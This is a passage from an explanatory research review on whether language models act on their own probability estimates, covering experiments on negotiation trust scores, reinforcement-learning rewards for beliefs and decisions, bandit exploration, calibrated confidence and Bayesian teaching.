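Models can find good trades when their task is to help both sides. Yang and Nyarko had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and proposed a replacement deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Pairs accepted 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that people's own deals almost never contained. Acceptance doesn't prove both sides were better off, but people in this group were also more satisfied with their final deals than people who kept their original ones. GPT-4.1 had no payoff of its own to protect, so it didn't face the part of the task that the car sellers handled badly.

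*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether models can learn from instructions alone to use what they know. Five agents negotiated a series of 20 projects, and each deal needed four votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each project, the agents scored how much they trusted one another, and carried only these scores into the next negotiation.

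In one of two settings, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast gave the saboteur the lowest score at least 91% of the time. Yet they reached agreement in 36% to 45% of negotiations, depending on how they calculated trust, compared with 46% for agents without trust scores. Some rejected acceptable deals from agents they trusted because they thought it was too early to settle.

The researchers then reran the negotiations with the same trust scores but added instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. Agreement rose to between 62% and 66%. Since the scores hadn't changed, better beliefs can't explain the improvement. Agents who received the instructions with random scores agreed 56% of the time, so the instructions had some effect by themselves. That leaves 6 to 11 percentage points attributable to the information in the real scores.

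In a setting with more stubborn negotiators, the same change raised agreement by only 4 to 8 points, which could be chance. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur there about 98% of the time when they chose their own criteria for trust, but the instructions made no clear difference to how often they reached agreement.

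## Does training one part improve the other?

Sarker and colleagues got some agents to make more deals by adding instructions on how to use trust scores the agents already had. Training allows a stronger test of the same kind because it changes the model itself. If a model's probabilities and choices come from one ability, training either one should improve the other. If they come from separate abilities, researchers should be able to improve one without changing the other.

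Improvement in the untrained part is good evidence that the parts share something. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that they don't, because a model can learn a habit that it applies only to prompts like those in its training.

### Four ways to reward a model

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, a formula scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers used the tables with five features, the hail forecasts, and clinical notes about invented patients whose illnesses and symptoms follow a known statistical network. For each patient, the model estimated the probability of pneumonia or a cold and decided whether to order further evaluation.

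Write r for the reported probability, p for the reference probability, L(a, p) for the expected loss of action a at probability p, and M for the larger of the two costs. The three basic rewards are

belief reward = 1 − (r − p)²

decision reward = 1 − [L(action taken, p) − L(best action, p)] / M

alignment reward = 1 − [L(action taken, r) − L(belief-implied action, r)] / M.

The researchers combined these into four training schemes:

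- belief only, which uses the first reward;
- decision only, which uses the second;
- both separately, in which half of the examples ask for a probability and half for a decision;
- belief then matching action, in which the model reports a probability, earns the belief reward, and then earns the alignment reward for an action that fits its report.

The alignment reward does not depend on the reference probability, so it can reward a bad decision. Suppose the chance of hail is 40%, the loss is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a miss, and the model reports 20%.

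| Action | Belief reward | Decision reward | Alignment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 0.96 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Stays silent | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1 |

Warning is the right action, but staying silent gets the higher alignment reward because it is consistent with the mistaken report. The fourth scheme therefore depends on the belief reward to correct the report.

### Results in two formats

Sun and colleagues tested each trained model in two formats. In one, the model reported its probability and made its decision in separate conversations. In the other, it reported first and then decided in the same conversation, where it could still see the probability it had reported. Even before training, the single-conversation format reduced total regret, although the reported probabilities were no better.

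The table shows how much each scheme changed Qwen3-8B's average losses, compared with the untrained model in the same format. Negative numbers are improvements. The scale is the same as in the earlier benchmark, where tossing a coin gave an average loss of about 0.22.

| Task | Training | Belief loss | Total regret, separate conversations | Total regret, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Belief only | −0.045 | −0.031 | −0.046 |
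| Tables | Decision only | −0.013 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| Tables | Both separately | −0.048 | −0.042 | −0.042 |
| Tables | Belief then action | −0.046 | −0.041 | −0.046 |
| Weather | Belief only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Weather | Decision only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Weather | Both separately | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Weather | Belief then action | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |
| Clinical | Belief only | −0.079 | −0.025 | −0.037 |
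| Clinical | Decision only | −0.035 | −0.180 | −0.073 |
| Clinical | Both separately | −0.069 | −0.153 | −0.089 |
| Clinical | Belief then action | −0.076 | −0.042 | −0.114 |

The weather task separates the two abilities most clearly. Belief training greatly improved the model's reports, but only about a fifth of that improvement carried over to decisions made in a separate conversation. When the model could see its report while deciding, almost nine tenths carried over. The model could use its better numbers when they were in front of it, but it mostly didn't draw on the same knowledge when asked only for a decision.

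Decision training had the opposite effect. In separate conversations, it cut regret by 0.184 but belief loss by only 0.020. When the model had to report a probability first, decision training cut regret by only 0.032. The untrained model had less regret to remove in this format, but that can't fully explain the smaller gain, because training on both parts cut regret by 0.123 in the same format. Decision training therefore left at least 0.09 of avoidable regret.

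The results for the tables give less support to the idea of two abilities. Over two thirds of the gain from belief training carried over to separate decisions, and belief training improved those decisions more than decision training did. This may be because the model can estimate a probability from a table by counting rows, and it can do that in the same way whatever the question. There is no such procedure for estimating the chance of hail from a few phrases about the atmosphere, so the model may have learned to link those phrases to a number but used that link only when asked for a number.

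Training on both parts separately was the safest choice, with clear gains in every task and format. Training the model to match its action to its report was much less reliable. On the weather task, this scheme was nearly the best when the model gave its report and decision in the same conversation. It was nearly useless when they were in two separate conversations. There, the reports improved but the decisions hardly changed, so the two agreed 33 percentage points less often than before training.

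### A second model

The researchers repeated the training with Llama 3.1 8B. On the tables, belief training cut belief loss by 0.051 but had little effect on separate decisions (a change of −0.007, with a margin of error of 0.018). Decision training cut regret by 0.075 but didn't improve the reports. Training on both cut regret by 0.104.

Belief training made Llama's weather decisions worse, though its reported probabilities became more accurate. Regret rose by 0.228 in separate conversations and by 0.042 in one conversation. The size of these effects is doubtful because the paper reports that belief loss fell by 0.466 in one format and 0.053 in the other. The model received the same prompt for its probability in both formats, so the two changes should have been about equal, as they were in the other cases. The scheme that rewarded matching actions also raised regret on this task, by 0.034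 in the same format used in training.

### New thresholds and a third option

A model could lower its regret in training by memorising what to do at each pair of costs. To check for this, Sun and colleagues trained new copies of Qwen3-8B on the tables with decision thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then tested them at those thresholds and at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In separate conversations, training on both parts cut regret by 0.027 at the old thresholds and 0.025 at the new ones. The scheme with matching actions cut it by 0.067 at the old thresholds and 0.070 at the new ones.

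This test provides little evidence about decision training, which produced no clear gain at either set of thresholds. It isn't a real test of belief training either, because belief training never involves a threshold.

In a second, more useful test, the researchers added an option to defer in the clinical task, with a penalty that made deferring the best choice at intermediate probabilities. None of the models had seen this option in training. In separate conversations, decision training still cut Qwen's regret by 0.123, compared with 0.036 for belief training. For Llama, the figures were 0.072 and 0.006. The models trained on decisions had therefore learned something more flexible than a list of yes/no answers.

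### Choosing among unknown rewards

An earlier experiment tested whether reinforcement learning helps models act on what they know when they also have to gather information. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of coloured buttons, each with an unknown average reward, and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. On each press, the model has to choose between the immediate reward from the best button so far and trying another that may be better.

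The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule handles this trade-off by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each button's average. In a standard version, the player presses the button with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after ten presses, green has an average of 0.5 from eight presses and blue has 0.3 from two. Green's value is 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and blue's is 0.3 + 1.52 = 1.82, so the rule picks blue, although green has paid better. A button that nobody has pressed comes before both.

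Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the rule, calculate the values and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it calculated to have the highest value actually did. They counted its action as optimal if it pressed that button, and greedy if it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

| Share of all decisions | Optimal | Greedy | Other |
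|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The paper reports that the model reasoned correctly 87% of the time, although the first row adds up to about 90%. With either figure, the model usually worked out which button to press and then pressed a different one. After reasoning correctly, it took the optimal action only 24% of the time and the greedy action 64% of the time.

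Most of this apparent gap between knowing and doing may come from one repeated fault, refusing to try new buttons. The UCB rule selects an untried button as long as one remains, so a model with this fault will fail at every step. When the researchers made models try every button at the start, the 27B model came close to the UCB rule's results.

They then trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions to earn more reward, letting them reason before each press. Regret fell for both. With ten buttons, the share that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points from 40%. It also became less likely to repeat the button that appeared most often in its history. When there were few repetitions, that rate fell from 70% to 35%. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised coverage further, from about 50% to 70%. The detailed count of knowing and doing comes from the 27B model, so the lower regret in the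 smaller models doesn't show how much they improved by acting better on the same knowledge.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained models that matched the UCB rule's results and kept their advantage in games six times as long. But much of the improvement came from exploiting known rewards more skilfully. The trained models were more likely than untrained ones to stop exploring too early and get stuck with a bad option, a failure that a good average score can hide.

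In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to draft a plan before searching scientific papers. One aim was to stop models from repeating the same search after they had worked out that the answer was probably in another section. The trained models searched more efficiently without losing accuracy, as we would expect if they acted more often on what they knew. But the training rewarded the plan as well as the final answer, so better plans could also explain the gain.

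Some failures to explore may be failures of belief. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) attributes them to models' inability to identify which regions of a search space are uncertain, because they rely too heavily on the data points already in the prompt. Removing those data points eliminated the problem. A model that can't identify uncertain regions has no basis for choosing to explore them, however well it makes decisions.

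*STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that counting mismatches also doesn't show how much they hurt performance. A greedy press does almost no harm if the familiar button is nearly as good as the best one. The paper therefore compares an agent with an ideal player that has only the same information, so the agent isn't penalized for missing facts it couldn't have known.

### Training for calibrated confidence

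Outside experiments like these, the reference probability is rarely available, but a reward can use the outcome instead. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer questions and state their confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)².

The first term rewards correct answers and the second is the Brier score. One might worry that a model would choose an answer that is certainly wrong and give it zero confidence, since that makes the Brier score perfect. The reward prevents this. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating q = p gives an expected reward of

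p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score doesn't have this property. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with training on correctness alone, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with correctness alone. On six other sets of questions, the new reward gave a calibration error of 0.21 instead of 0.46 and slightly higher accuracy, at 56.2% instead of 53.9%.

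Choosing an answer is a kind of decision, and the model barely changed in how well it did this when its confidence scores became much better. But the study measured accuracy, discrimination, the Brier score and calibration error, none of which involves a choice with stated consequences. The researchers also used the confidence scores to select among several answers to the same question, but a program made the selection, not the model. Their results don't show whether the model would decline to answer when a mistake would have serious consequences.

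Two later studies also leave open whether training a model's uncertainty estimates improves its decisions. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the correctness-minus-Brier reward and adds the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based only on the Brier score with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's answers are. It judges both by the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Given the weather results, we can't assume that better estimates improve the model's own decisions.

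### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models on choices and then also measured their beliefs. A model acted as a booking assistant for a simulated user with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted.

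The researchers trained models to imitate one of two teachers. The "oracle" always recommended the flight the user wanted. The Bayesian assistant started by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, updated their probabilities after each round, and recommended its best guess, which was often wrong early on. The table shows how often the models recommended the right flight after five rounds.

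| Model | Untrained | Trained on the oracle | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian assistant scored 81%, and random guessing would score 33%. The student learned more from the assistant's educated guesses than from the oracle's right answers. In the first round, the oracle's recommendation depends on preferences the student could not yet have learned, while the assistant's depends only on the evidence so far. Sun and colleagues' decision reward has a similar advantage, because it rewards the best action given the evidence even when that action happens to turn out badly.

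Training Gemma on the Bayesian assistant's flight recommendations also improved its recommendations in other areas. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 66% for hotels and from 54% to 73% for real products in a web shop.

Qiu and colleagues also asked the models what they believed, with questions such as how much the user cared about price on a scale from 1 to 5. They used the answers to calculate which flight each model should recommend. The recommendations calculated from the trained models' answers were substantially better than those from the untrained models' answers, and the best came from the models that had imitated the Bayesian assistant. Training on choices therefore improved the models' stated beliefs, although decision training hardly did so in the weather task.

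The difference may come from what each task requires. The flight task has hundreds of possible users and new flights in every round, so a model can't do well without working out what the user wants. It can also report a preference in the same terms it needs to choose a flight. In the weather task, a model might do well without judging each day separately. If the chance of hail were 20% on half of the days and 40% on the rest, a model that ignored the weather and warned at thresholds up to 0.3 would have an average regret below 0.01.

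Even in Qiu and colleagues' study, the models didn't fully use their beliefs. Recommendations calculated from their stated beliefs were generally better than the ones they gave directly. The task also had only one goal, to match the user's choice, so it didn't test whether the models could adjust their decisions when some mistakes were worse than others.

### Beliefs that reports don't show

Sun and colleagues suggest that decision training may teach a shortcut that bypasses beliefs, but they can observe only that the model's reports improved little. Training might have improved an internal estimate of the chance of hail that the model uses for warnings but not when asked for a number. In that case, belief and choice would have improved together, even though the reports improved little.

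Their figures give this objection some support. If decision training had only taught Qwen3-8B to weigh costs properly against the probability it reports, its decisions should have agreed with its reports more often. On the weather task they agreed 12 percentage points less often, yet regret fell sharply, so the decisions must have improved in some way that didn't depend on the reports. On the clinical task agreement rose by 18 points, so better use of the reported probability could explain part of the gain.

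Evidence from inside Qiu and colleagues' models shows that training on choices can create beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the user's preferences from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B. The probes could read almost nothing from the untrained model, but after training on either teacher's recommendations, the preferences became readable in the middle layers, although nobody had trained the model to state them.

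The researchers then calculated the best recommendation from these decoded beliefs and compared it with the model's own.

| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | Model's own choice | Choice calculated from decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Bayesian assistant | 84% | 86% |
| Trained on the oracle | 69% | 78% |

The first model used nearly all the information the probes could find. The second contained information that its choices didn't reflect, so judging its beliefs by its choices alone would underrate them. Part of the nine-point gap may come from the calculation, which compares the flights without error once it has the preferences.

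A model doesn't always use the information that can be read from its internals, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also overwrote the internal preferences and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't change. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant responded correctly 77% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case. The model trained on the oracle scored 52%, close to chance, and giving it the first model's internal preferences raised its score only to 61%. The two kinds of training on choices had therefore produced different beliefs and different ways of using them.

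These findings make hidden improvement plausible for the weather task but don't establish it. A model that had only learned a good fixed threshold for warnings would also show better decisions, unchanged reports and lower agreement. A memorised list of answers would not easily explain the gains with the defer option, but those gains come from the clinical task and could reflect better handling of costs.

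Researchers could separate these explanations by finding the threshold at which the trained model switches from warning to silence on each day. If the threshold stays the same whatever the weather, the model has learned a shortcut. If the threshold follows the reference probability but the report does not, decision training has improved a belief that the model doesn't report. Probes trained before and after decision training could then show whether the model already held that belief.
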